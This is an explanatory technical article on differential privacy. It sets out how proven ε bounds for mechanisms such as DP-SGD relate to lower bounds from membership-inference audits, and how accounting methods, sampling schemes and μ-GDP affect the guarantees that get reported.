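# Proven bounds and attack results in privacy measurement: how they relate and how to report them together

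## What a proven bound and an attack result each say

Privacy measurement tries to quantify how much the output of a computation, such as a table of census counts or the weights of a neural network, reveals about the people whose data went into it. There are two common ways to do this. Mathematicians can prove a limit on what any attacker could learn from the output, and testers can attack the output and record how often they succeed. Both results can be expressed in terms of ε (epsilon), the parameter of differential privacy, with the proof giving an upper bound and the attack a lower bound.

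Interest in privacy proofs grew out of failures to protect released data. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released state employees' health records after removing names, addresses and social security numbers. In *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) recount how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, spent $20 and identified the governor's file by matching the records to voter rolls by sex, zip code and date of birth. They attribute the failure to the lack of a formal guarantee or a precise model of the attacks the release should withstand. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), avoids this problem because it does not rely on a list of attacks. Its most prominent use so far is in the published tables of the 2020 US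 Census, according to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025).

### Differential privacy

The definition applies to a mechanism, meaning a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output. It compares what the mechanism does on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one privacy unit. Some authors count datasets as neighbours when one has an extra unit, others when one unit replaces another. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

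Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If we ignore δ, the factor e^ε caps how much one unit of data can multiply the probability of any outcome. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and roughly 3,000 at ε = 8. If a harmful outcome has a 1% chance of occurring without a person's data, adding the data can raise that chance to at most 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the calculated cap is about 3,000%, which is above 100%, so the inequality places no limit on the chance of this outcome.

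The term δ is a small fixed allowance added to the bound set by ε. Practitioners normally set it far below 1/n because, as Sarwate and colleagues point out, a mechanism that publishes one record chosen at random from n, with no noise, satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. People often describe δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails, meaning that the ratio of probabilities exceeds e^ε. Keeping that probability at or below δ is enough to satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but Sarwate and colleagues note that it isn't necessary. A mechanism can exceed e^ε more often than δ and still satisfy the definition, because a small overshoot uses up only a little of the allowance.

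The privacy unit matters as much as ε, and an ε reported without one is close to meaningless. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST finalised in March 2025, give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single transaction, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less. It does not stop an attacker from working out whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those totals differ by far more than one transaction. If the unit is everything one customer bought, the guarantee covers that difference too.

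Even when the guarantee applies to whole persons, it covers only the difference that a person's own data makes. If the stand's statistics show that most people named Joe like the drink, an attacker can guess that a particular Joe does, whether or not he ever bought one. Near and Darais count this as outside the guarantee. The guarantee does cover every later use of the output. Nobody without access to the original data can weaken it by further computation, a property called immunity to post-processing. Fioretto and colleagues conclude from this that the protection extends to attacks not yet invented.

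Much of the evidence on how proofs and attacks compare comes from a single mechanism, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard way to train a machine-learning model under differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to reduce its error) and makes a small adjustment. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the private version. At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch, computes a separate gradient for every example in it, shrinks, or "clips", any gradient longer than a fixed length, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that length. Clipping limits what one example can contribute, and the noise obscures a contribution of that size. Each step still leaks a little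 information about the training data, and an analysis called an accountant combines the leakage from all the steps into one ε at a chosen δ.

Such training lowers accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in which the best private models reached only 60% accuracy at a proven ε of about 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80%, compared with more than 99% without privacy. An ε of 8 corresponds to a proven factor of about 3,000, which offers little reassurance. This is why researchers hope, as Modi and colleagues say they do, that the real leakage is much smaller than the proof allows, and why they want to measure it.

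### The guessing game

Differential privacy can be defined equivalently in terms of an attacker's mistakes, which gives a tester something to carry out as a test. Wasserman and Zhou proposed this interpretation in 2010, and Kairouz and colleagues developed it in 2015, according to *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019).

The person at stake here is called Jessie, as in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the idea to the 2020 Census. The tester prepares two datasets that are identical except that one includes Jessie's record. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the rounds that follow. In each round, the tester flips a fair coin to choose a dataset, runs the mechanism on it and gives the attacker the output. The attacker, who knows both datasets in full and lacks only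 the result of the coin flip, scores how likely it is that Jessie's record was included. After many rounds, the tester picks a threshold to turn the scores into guesses, then calculates two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of rounds with Jessie's record in which the guess was "in". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of rounds without her record in which the guess was "in".

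Both rates are necessary, because an attacker who always answers "in" has a TPR of 100% and has learned nothing. What betrays leakage is a TPR well above the FPR, and here the definition bites directly. Let S be the set of outputs to which the attacker responds "in". The probability of S with Jessie's record is the TPR, and without it the FPR, so the inequality above becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

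*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) makes this substitution for datasets that differ in one user's whole contribution, and adds the mirror image for the guess "out": the true negative rate can be at most e^ε times the false negative rate, plus δ. (The false negative rate, FNR, is 1 − TPR.)

An attacker can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. A cautious attacker rarely accuses wrongly but misses most members. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) builds a general theory on the curve that results, the trade-off curve, which gives for each false positive rate the lowest false negative rate that any attack can reach. If the output carries no information about Jessie, the curve is the straight line FNR = 1 − FPR, which is what blind guessing achieves. The further the curve sags below that line, the easier the two datasets are to tell apart. In these terms (ε, δ)-differential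 privacy requires that, for every neighbouring pair, the curve never drop below either of two straight lines:

FPR + e^ε · FNR = 1 − δ and e^ε · FPR + FNR = 1 − δ.

When the mechanism trains a model, the game is called membership inference, and the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Testers usually plant a canary instead of using a real person's record. A canary is a record chosen to be easy to notice, such as an image with a wrong label. If the finished model confidently assigns that wrong label to the image, it has probably memorised the canary, since nothing else in the data would have led it to that label. An experiment like this, designed to produce a lower bound on ε, is called an audit.

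The attacker's success depends on the threat model, meaning what the tester lets the attacker see and control. Modi and colleagues classify threat models by both. An attacker with full-state access sees every intermediate version of the model, while a hidden-state attacker sees only the final one. An attacker may be limited to planting ordinary inputs or may be able to dictate the gradient that a canary contributes at each step. Dictating the gradient gives the attacker far more power, but many real attackers could not do it.

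### The order of the three values

Behind both kinds of number stands a third, the true ε. For a given δ, Modi and colleagues define it as the largest value that

ln( (Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − δ) / Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] )

takes over all neighbouring pairs and all sets of outputs. For most mechanisms of practical interest nobody knows it, as there are far too many pairs and sets to search. A proof gets around the search by showing that no choice whatever can exceed some number. An audit makes one choice, a particular pair of datasets and a particular rule for guessing, and obtains ln((TPR − δ)/FPR), which cannot exceed the largest value over all choices. So

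measured lower bound ≤ true ε ≤ proven upper bound.

The right-hand inequality holds only if the proof is correct and the software does what the proof describes. The left-hand inequality is statistical, because a tester estimates TPR and FPR from a limited number of rounds, and chance could push the estimate above the true value. An audit, as *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) uses the term, therefore returns a lower bound with a confidence level. At 95% confidence, a sound procedure returns a bound above the true ε in at most one audit in twenty. If a measured lower bound exceeds the proven upper bound, the claimed guarantee is false at that confidence level, and Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, attribute this to an error in either the mathematical analysis or the implementation.

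A proof applies to every dataset and every attacker within its assumptions. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) describes an audit as estimating probabilities for fixed pairs of inputs, which the tester may have crafted for the purpose. A measured value of 0.5 therefore establishes that the true ε is at least 0.5, but the true ε could be as high as the proven bound. Better attacks may raise the measured value, which is why Modi and colleagues call their own measured quantity a "moving target".

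The true ε depends on the threat model. Standard proofs for DP-SGD treat all the intermediate models as part of the output. If the trainer publishes only the final model, the proven bound still holds because the final model is part of that output, but the true ε for what the attacker sees may be lower. If a hidden-state audit, in which the attacker sees only the final model, gives a result well below the proven bound, the attack may have been weak or the mechanism may leak less in that setting.

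### Randomised response, where the two values meet

In randomised response, an old and simple mechanism, all the quantities in the ordering are equal. Survey researchers have used it since 1965 to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answer is therefore truthful three times in four, and anyone who says "yes" can attribute the answer to the coins.

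The privacy unit is one person's true answer, so neighbouring datasets differ in whether that answer is yes or no. A person whose true answer is yes reports "yes" with probability 0.75, and a person whose true answer is no reports "yes" with probability 0.25, a ratio of 3. For the report "no", the two probabilities are swapped, so the larger is again 3 times the smaller. These are the only possible reports, so the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the smallest ε possible at that δ.

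The obvious attack on randomised response is to believe what the respondent reports. If a true "yes" is the thing to detect, this attack has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, which gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3. Because these rates are exact, the lower bound equals the proven upper bound, and the true ε must be ln 3. A tester who had to estimate the rates from a few hundred surveys would normally report a lower value, to allow for chance. The attack also lies exactly on the boundary that the definition sets for the trade-off curve, since 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1. Steinke and colleagues make the general point that under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), an attacker can guess a fair coin flip correctly with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and that randomised response lets the attacker reach this limit. For ε = ln 3, the limit is 75%.

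An ε of 1.10 does not always correspond to a 75% chance of reporting the true answer. Cyffers extends the survey to a question with 3,790 possible answers, one per emoji. At the same ε, the mechanism returns a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time, and reporting the right one with probability 75% would take an ε of about 9.3. An attacker who wants to tell two particular emoji apart, and who guesses the first only when it is reported, has a TPR of 3/3,792 and an FPR of 1/3,792. The worst-case ratio is still 3, although a tester would need many thousands of rounds to observe it.

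Agreement this close is harder to find for more complicated mechanisms. In *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, Arcolezi and Gambs attacked eight methods that people can use to randomise their own data before sending it, all with a proven ε of 2. The measured ε was nearly 2 for the many-answer version of randomised response, but as low as 1 for several other methods and about 0.5 for one that first compresses each answer to a single bit. They leave open whether better attacks would close the gap or whether the proofs are loose.

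In machine learning, audits usually measure less privacy loss than the proven bound allows. Steinke and colleagues audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries in a single training run, letting the attacker see every intermediate model and choose the canaries' gradients. At 95% confidence, they measured 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 where the proven bounds were 1, 2, 4 and 8. Audits that train many models have come closer. Modi and colleagues count several that came within about 30% of the proven bound, some with access to only the final model. However, those audits used statistical shortcuts that can inflate the measured value and sometimes give up the formal confidence guarantee, so the shortcuts may account for part of the agreement.

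## How the proven bound is computed

For a DP-SGD run, an accountant computes ε at a chosen δ from three settings: the amount of noise added per step, the share of the data sampled at each step, and the number of steps. The calculation does not use the training data or the size of the model. For example, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 to 81.4% accuracy and reported ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, later re-analysed the run and gave its noise setting as 9.4, its sampling rate as 2^14/50,000 (an average batch of 16,384 images, or about 33% of the data) and its length as 2,000 steps.

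### Noise and sampling

Clipping limits the length of each example's gradient vector to at most C. Adding Jessie's image to a batch, or removing it, therefore changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, which is called the sensitivity of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ, the noise multiplier, is 9.4 in this run. Since the sensitivity and the noise both scale with C, C cancels out of the privacy calculation.

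The proof has to cover an attacker who knows every other gradient in the batch and can subtract them all. That leaves the noise, plus a gradient of length at most C if the batch contained Jessie's image. The attacker knows the direction of that gradient and can ignore every other direction. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) explains that this reduces each step to a single number, which is why the size of the model doesn't matter. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the number comes from a normal distribution centred on 0 if the image was absent and on 1/σ if it was present. Here 1/σ is about 0.106, so the two distributions overlap almost completely. If a fair coin flip decided whether the image was included, an attacker who saw one such step would guess correctly only 52% of the time.

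The small shifts add up over 2,000 steps. If every batch contained Jessie's image, an attacker could sum the 2,000 numbers, and the distance between the two cases would grow by a factor of √2,000, to 4.76 standard deviations. This corresponds to an ε of about 31 at δ = 10^-5.

Random sampling lowers ε. Under Poisson sampling, which most DP-SGD accountants assume, every example joins every batch independently with the same probability, here 0.328. Jessie's image then takes part in about 655 of the 2,000 steps. An attacker who knew which 655 could discard the rest, leaving a distance of √655 × 0.106, or 2.72 standard deviations, and an ε of just under 15. Because the trainer keeps the selection secret, the attacker must add up all the steps, including about 1,345 that contain only noise. This reduces the distance to about 1.57 and ε to about 7.45. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the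 improvement comes from using the image less often and the other half from hiding when it was used. Researchers call this benefit privacy amplification by sampling, and it disappears if the trainer reveals the batches.

### Adding up 2,000 steps

Those figures come from the tightest methods now available. Earlier methods gave much larger values for the same training because it is hard to combine many steps into one guarantee (composition) without overestimating the privacy loss.

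Basic composition adds the ε and δ values of the individual steps. If each of T steps satisfies (ε₀, δ₀)-differential privacy, together they satisfy (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-differential privacy. For a total δ of 10^-5 over 2,000 steps, each step can have a δ₀ of 5 × 10^-9. At that δ₀, one step of the CIFAR-10 run has an ε₀ of about 0.2, so the total ε is about 400. This bound is worthless as a guarantee because it allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e^400.

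Basic composition is so loose because it assumes the worst-case privacy loss at every step. Suppose a survey using randomised response asks one person the same yes-or-no question 100 times, with fresh coins each time. Each answer has an ε of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so basic composition gives a total of 110. An observer would learn that much only if all 100 reports matched the truth, which happens about 3 times in 10 trillion. On average, 75 reports match and 25 don't. Each mismatch cancels one match, which leaves a privacy loss of 50 × 1.10 = 55.

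The privacy loss, which accumulates in this example, is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability on one dataset to its probability on the neighbouring dataset. A report that matches the truth adds 1.10 to the total, and one that doesn't subtracts 1.10. Since δ allows for very improbable outcomes, a good accountant should calculate how large the total loss is likely to get rather than its maximum possible value.

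Rényi differential privacy bounds an exponential average of the privacy loss. Write L for the privacy loss, and pick a number α greater than 1, called the order. A mechanism satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours, the average of e^((α−1)L) is at most e^((α−1)ρ). Large losses dominate this average, and more so at higher orders. The definition is useful because, at any fixed α, the values of ρ add up across steps, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as in training.

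To get back to ε, the accountant uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. It implies that L exceeds ε with probability at most e^((α−1)(ρ−ε)). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1),

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula holds at every order, so the accountant tries many and keeps the lowest result. For the CIFAR-10 run at α = 4, each step contributes about 0.00246 and 2,000 steps give ρ = 4.91. The second term is 11.51/3 = 3.84, for a total of 8.75. Orders 3 and 5 do worse, at 9.43 and 9.03.

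De and colleagues used a Rényi accountant and reported 8, not 8.75. The conversion explains the difference. Markov's inequality limits how often the loss exceeds ε at all, but the definition of differential privacy charges little for a small overshoot. A sharper conversion takes advantage of this:

ε = ρ + log((α − 1)/α) + (log(1/δ) − log α)/(α − 1).

At α = 4 it gives 8.0, with the same ρ and the same training.

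Even the sharper conversion reduces a whole distribution to one average per order. Numerical accountants keep the full distribution, called the privacy loss distribution. They tabulate the possible losses from one step on a fine grid, rounding so that the result cannot understate the leakage. Because losses add, the total loss for the run is a sum of 2,000 such losses, and the fast Fourier transform computes its distribution quickly. The δ for any ε is then the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) over that distribution, where L is the total loss. Only losses above ε count, and they count more the further they exceed it.

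Gomez and colleagues analysed the CIFAR-10 run with a numerical accountant. They found that distinguishing the neighbours is almost exactly as hard as distinguishing two normal distributions 1.57 standard deviations apart. A guarantee in this form is called μ-GDP, here with μ = 1.57. At δ = 10^-5, it converts to the ε of 7.45 above.

| Accounting method | ε at δ = 10^-5 | Main source of slack |
|---|---|---|
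| Basic composition | about 400 | Charges every step at its worst |
| Rényi, standard conversion | 8.75 | Keeps one average per order, and counts small overshoots in full |
| Rényi, sharper conversion | 8.0 | Keeps one average per order |
| Privacy loss distribution | about 7.45 | Rounds to a grid and cuts off extreme tails |

The gap between the last three rows is typical. *Efficient privacy loss accounting for subsampling and random allocation* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) reports that converting from Rényi bounds usually loosens the bound on ε by 10–20% when training passes over the data many times. The same paper describes privacy loss distributions as the standard approach for DP-SGD, with support in libraries from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Gomez and colleagues treat the output of numerical accountants as exact up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, partly because audits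 come close to the computed values when the attacker may choose the entire training dataset. So for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling and an attacker who sees every step, better accounting can improve the bound very little. An older paper's ε may still fall by about a tenth when recalculated. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) recommends recalculating older results before comparing them with new ones, because otherwise part of the newer method's apparent advantage comes from its accountant.

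### Finding the worst pair

The privacy loss distribution is computed for one pair of neighbouring datasets, but the guarantee must hold for all pairs, so even a precise calculation is no use if it starts from the wrong one. Many privacy accountants use the worst pair for a single step, on the assumption that it remains the worst after thousands of steps. Lebeda and colleagues show that this assumption can fail.

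Their smallest counterexample is a variant of randomised response. The mechanism outputs a single bit, which is 0 with probability 3/4 if Jessie's record is absent and with probability 1/4 if the mechanism uses it. Sampling includes the record half of the time, so with Jessie in the dataset both outputs are equally likely. After one run, removing Jessie is at least as revealing as adding her at every ε ≥ 0, but after two runs the order depends on ε. At ε = 0.29, adding her requires a δ of 0.229 and removing her requires 0.167, while at ε = 0.69 adding her requires 0.0625 and removing her requires 0.125. An accountant that considered only removal, based on the one-run result, would therefore report a δ of 0.167 at ε = 0.29, which is too low to be a valid upper bound because the correct value is 0.229.

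An easy remedy in this case is to calculate both directions separately and take the larger value, as Google's library already does. Lebeda and colleagues also conjecture that the problem never arises for the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD. They searched a wide range of settings and found no counterexample.

The worst case is harder to identify when neighbours differ by replacing a record and each step draws a batch of fixed size. A record's gradient can then point in opposite directions at different steps, so k steps give k + 1 combinations to check, and no one has proved that the worst case is among them. A safe upper bound still exists, but the numerical accountant that Lebeda and colleagues built for this setting did not generally improve on the older Rényi method. Numerical accountants are therefore near-exact only for particular combinations of mechanism, sampling and neighbouring relation.

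### What the reported ε covers

The value of 7.45 depends on how the analyst defines neighbours. Gomez and colleagues used the add/remove relation, under which one dataset has an extra record. If one record instead replaces another, a gradient of length C can change to one of length C in the opposite direction, which moves the sum by 2C. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, by Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, states that covering this case takes roughly twice the noise. With the noise left at 9.4, a Gaussian approximation gives the CIFAR-10 run a replace-one ε of about 18. An add/remove figure is therefore too low for a reader who wants replace-one protection, while a replace-one figure is higher than necessary for a reader who only cares about adding and removing. Some papers use a compromise called zero-out adjacency, which replaces the record with a blank whose gradient is always zero. This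 keeps the two datasets the same size and requires only as much noise as add/remove.

Under add/remove, the exact number of records is private, but trainers commonly use it to set the sampling rate. Lebeda and colleagues regard this as a small detail for Poisson sampling and suggest using a private estimate instead. Using the exact number without accounting for its privacy makes the reported ε slightly too low.

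The privacy unit can matter more. In the CIFAR-10 run it is one training image. De and colleagues trained on several altered versions of each image but averaged their gradients before clipping, so all the versions together moved the sum by at most C. The gradients of two separate photographs of the same person would be clipped separately. Removing both photographs could then move the sum by 2C in a step that sampled both, and the ε for that person would again be about 18. With more photographs it would be higher. A per-record ε is too low for people who contributed several records, unless the trainer also limits each person's total contribution.

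Hyperparameter tuning can also make a reported ε too low. Developers usually train many models with different settings and publish the best, and every run uses the private data. De and colleagues say that they did not count this privacy loss because they preferred thorough sweeps, which show how the settings affect accuracy. Suppose a developer makes ten runs with the privacy settings of the CIFAR-10 example. Composition treats them as one run of 20,000 steps, with an ε of about 33 for releasing all ten models. Publishing only the best model reveals no more than this, provided the developer uses no further private data to choose it. The true ε may be far below 33, but an ε that covers only the published model's run is still too low for the whole process.

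The usual assumption that the attacker sees every intermediate model can make the reported ε too high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) points out that trainers don't usually release these models, and that theorists keep the assumption because they have only limited ways to prove anything without it. Modi and colleagues observe that trainers can often enforce a weaker threat model by computing their own gradients and not publishing checkpoints.

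### Poisson sampling in the proof, shuffling in the code

The most awkward mismatch is in how the software picks its batches. Poisson sampling suits the proof because each choice is independent of all the others. But Annamalai and colleagues explain that batches of varying size slow down modern training software, and that fetching random records from a dataset too large for memory requires constant reading from disk. Ordinary training avoids both problems by shuffling the dataset, cutting it into equal batches and working through them in order. Many developers of private models do the same, but report the ε that an accountant calculates for Poisson sampling.

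According to Feldman and Shenfeld's paper on efficient accounting, there is no practically useful way to compute the ε of shuffled training with Gaussian noise. The reported ε, which assumes Poisson sampling, is therefore not a proven bound for shuffled training. It may be close to the true value in some settings, but the known errors make it too low, since audits of shuffled models have measured more leakage than it allows.

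Lebeda and colleagues show how much the choice of batches can matter. They use a scheme that is easier to analyse, in which every step draws a fresh random batch of fixed size. Because the size is fixed, including Jessie's record pushes some other record out. If the displaced record's gradient points the opposite way, the sum moves by 2C instead of C, and the trainer needs exactly twice the noise for the same add/remove guarantee. They calculated the following values for a noise multiplier of 0.8, a sampling rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps.

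| δ | ε with fixed-size batches | ε with Poisson sampling | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 17.48 | 1.19 | about 15 |
| 10^-6 | 15.26 | 0.96 | about 16 |
| 10^-5 | 12.98 | 0.80 | about 16 |
| 10^-4 | 10.62 | 0.64 | about 17 |

The gap is smaller in the CIFAR-10 run, where fixed-size batches would raise ε from 7.45 to about 18, a factor of 2.4 instead of 16. The gap tends to be largest when the noise is low and each record is rarely used. An attacker can then sometimes identify the steps that used the record, so keeping the sampling secret protects it less. Allowing a larger δ doesn't close the gap. In the table, ε for fixed-size batches at δ = 10^-4 is still almost nine times ε for Poisson sampling at δ = 10^-7.

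Random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, is a recent alternative that keeps most of the convenience of shuffling. Like shuffling, it uses each record exactly once per pass through the data, but it assigns each record to a random batch independently of the others, so batch sizes vary a little. Feldman and Shenfeld cite experiments by Chua and colleagues in which models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling, and noticeably more accurate than models trained with Poisson sampling.

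Accounting for it takes a different calculation. The attacker knows that Jessie's record, if present, was in exactly one of the t batches, but not which one. The evidence for its presence is therefore an average over the t possible positions, so the accountant must add probability ratios, whereas ordinary composition adds their logarithms. The ratios span too wide a range for the usual Fourier method. Feldman and Shenfeld's first numerical solution, from February 2026, gave bounds no higher than those for Poisson sampling in their basic comparison, where the best earlier proofs had typically given bounds up to 20% higher.

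That solution was slow at high accuracy. For a training scheme with thousands of inner steps and more than ten thousand updates, computing the final ε to within 0.05 typically took more than an hour on one processor core. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, October 2026) removed most of this computing time by using a grid that is fine for small ratios and coarse for large ones. In one example from the same scheme, the new method computed the required distribution in 0.012 seconds and lowered the bound from 0.985 to 0.92 at δ = 10^-6 without changing the noise.

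A trainer who shuffles cannot assume that these figures apply. The proofs for random allocation depend on a reduction to a single worst-case record, and Van Dijk and Ertan give a counterexample showing that shuffling does not allow this reduction. Some negative results cover both shuffling and random allocation. For one pass through M batches, Van Dijk and Ertan cite a proof that no meaningful guarantee is possible if the noise multiplier is below 1/√(2 ln M), which is about 0.27 for a thousand batches and 0.19 for a million. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) gives similar limits for shuffling, which extend to Poisson sampling up to constant factors.

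For random allocation with more noise, van Dijk and Ertan prove that no attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by more than one percentage point after a single pass over the data. This result is for a noise multiplier of 1 and about 11.4 million examples in 1.14 million batches. No comparable guarantee is available for the same run with shuffling. Lebeda and colleagues advise trainers to use the sampling method that the proof assumes, and to disclose the discrepancy where that is impractical.

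## Stating the bound as a limit on attacks

An accountant produces an ε, while an attack produces a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR). To put them side by side, a reader needs to know how high a TPR the guarantee allows at the attack's FPR. The two inequalities from section 1 settle this for any (ε, δ) pair. Write α for the FPR (in the previous section, α was the order of a Rényi bound). The inequality for "in" guesses is then TPR ≤ e^ε · α + δ, and its mirror image for "out" guesses is 1 − α ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Solving the mirror image for the TPR, and adding that no rate can exceed 1, gives

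TPR ≤ min{1, e^ε · α + δ, 1 − e^−ε · (1 − α − δ)}.

In the randomised response survey, where ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, the second term sets a cap of 30% at an FPR of 10%, and the third term sets a cap of 80% at an FPR of 40%. The two terms are equal at an FPR of 25%, which is the FPR of the obvious attack.

### How much a single pair leaves out

When ε is large, the third term sets the cap from a very low FPR onward and keeps it close to 1. For the CIFAR-10 model of De and colleagues, with ε = 7.45 at δ = 10^-5, that range starts at an FPR of about 0.06%. At an FPR of 10%, the formula allows a TPR of 99.95%, or 99.97% with the originally reported ε of 8. An attacker could identify almost every member while misclassifying one non-member in ten. Gomez and colleagues call such a guarantee almost meaningless. When they computed the full trade-off curve for the same training run, the cap at an FPR of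 10% was 61%.

The formula is correct. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* notes that it describes the tightest curve that follows from the pair alone. The bound is loose because only one pair is reported. A single training run satisfies many pairs, with a smaller ε for every larger δ, and each pair caps the TPR. All the caps hold at once, so the lowest one applies. The CIFAR-10 run also satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.78 and δ = 0.395. Nobody would publish a δ that large, but at an FPR of 10% this pair lowers the cap to 61%.

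The pair with a tiny δ is informative only about extremely rare events. Section 1 gives ln((TPR − δ)/FPR) as a lower bound on ε. For the best possible attack on the CIFAR-10 model at an FPR of 10%, this is ln(0.61/0.1), or about 1.8. To get 7.45, the attacker would have to operate at an FPR of about 1 in 60 million, where even the best attack identifies only about 1 member in 27,000. A reader therefore can't tell from an attack result of 1.8 and a proven bound of 7.45 alone whether the attack was weak or perfect.

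### μ-GDP

One way to report the whole curve is to find a simple curve that fits it. Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) uses the one for telling apart two normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 0 if Jessie's record is absent and on μ if it is present. The best attack says "in" whenever the number drawn exceeds some threshold. For an FPR of α the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP if, for every pair of neighbours and every α, the attacker's false negative rate is at least

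f_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

or equivalently if TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ).

For the CIFAR-10 model, μ is 1.57. At an FPR of 10%, the threshold is 1.28, which is 0.29 below the centre of the second bell curve, so 61% of that curve lies above it. This matches the cap from the full computation. The comparison table in the paper by Gomez and colleagues lists μ = 1.3 for the same model, but that would give a cap of 51% and an ε of about 6, which doesn't fit their result. *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, a blog post by Kulynych, a co-author of the paper, also gives 1.57.

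Gomez and colleagues propose that researchers make μ the main number they report. The trainer first obtains the exact trade-off curve from a numerical accountant. Software then finds the smallest μ whose curve lies on or below the exact curve everywhere. This is quick because the accountant's curve consists of straight segments, so only the corners need checking. At a corner with false positive rate α and false negative rate β, the required μ is Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β), and the largest of these values is the μ to report. Earlier work derived μ from an approximation for infinitely many training steps, which could understate the leakage. The new procedure avoids this because its curve never lies above the accountant's.

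It may credit the mechanism with less, so the last step is to check the fit. Gomez and colleagues use a measure called regret, which is the smallest κ for which

f(α + κ) − κ ≤ f_μ(α) at every α,

where f is the exact curve. In a picture, κ is how far the exact curve has to move left and down before no part of it lies above the reported one. They regard a regret below 0.01 as good enough. At that level, the reported μ overstates the attacker's largest possible advantage, meaning the gap between TPR and FPR, by at most two percentage points.

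The regret for the CIFAR-10 model is about 0.001 with μ and 0.217 with the single pair. The pair's regret is higher because it allows an advantage of more than 99 points, where the curve allows about 57. Summarising the run by its Rényi bounds is hardly better, with a regret of 0.208. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues found a regret below 0.01 for any DP-SGD run with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps, assuming Poisson sampling and add/remove neighbours. Regret is an absolute difference, so a low value guarantees little at very small FPRs, where the caps themselves may be only a percent or two. However, logarithmic plots in the same paper show a close fit there for the runs they tested.

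Mechanisms also become easier to compare. Suppose two mechanisms add Gaussian noise, and the first has an ε of 8 at δ = 10^-9 while the second has an ε of 6 at δ = 10^-5. The first is more private despite its larger ε, because its μ is 1.26 and the second's is 1.31. At an FPR of 10%, these values cap the TPR at 49% and 51%, and the first mechanism's cap is lower at every other FPR too. Restated at δ = 10^-5, its ε is about 5.7. A reader who has only the two (ε, δ) pairs and doesn't know what noise was added can't rank the mechanisms, because the curves that the pairs imply cross.

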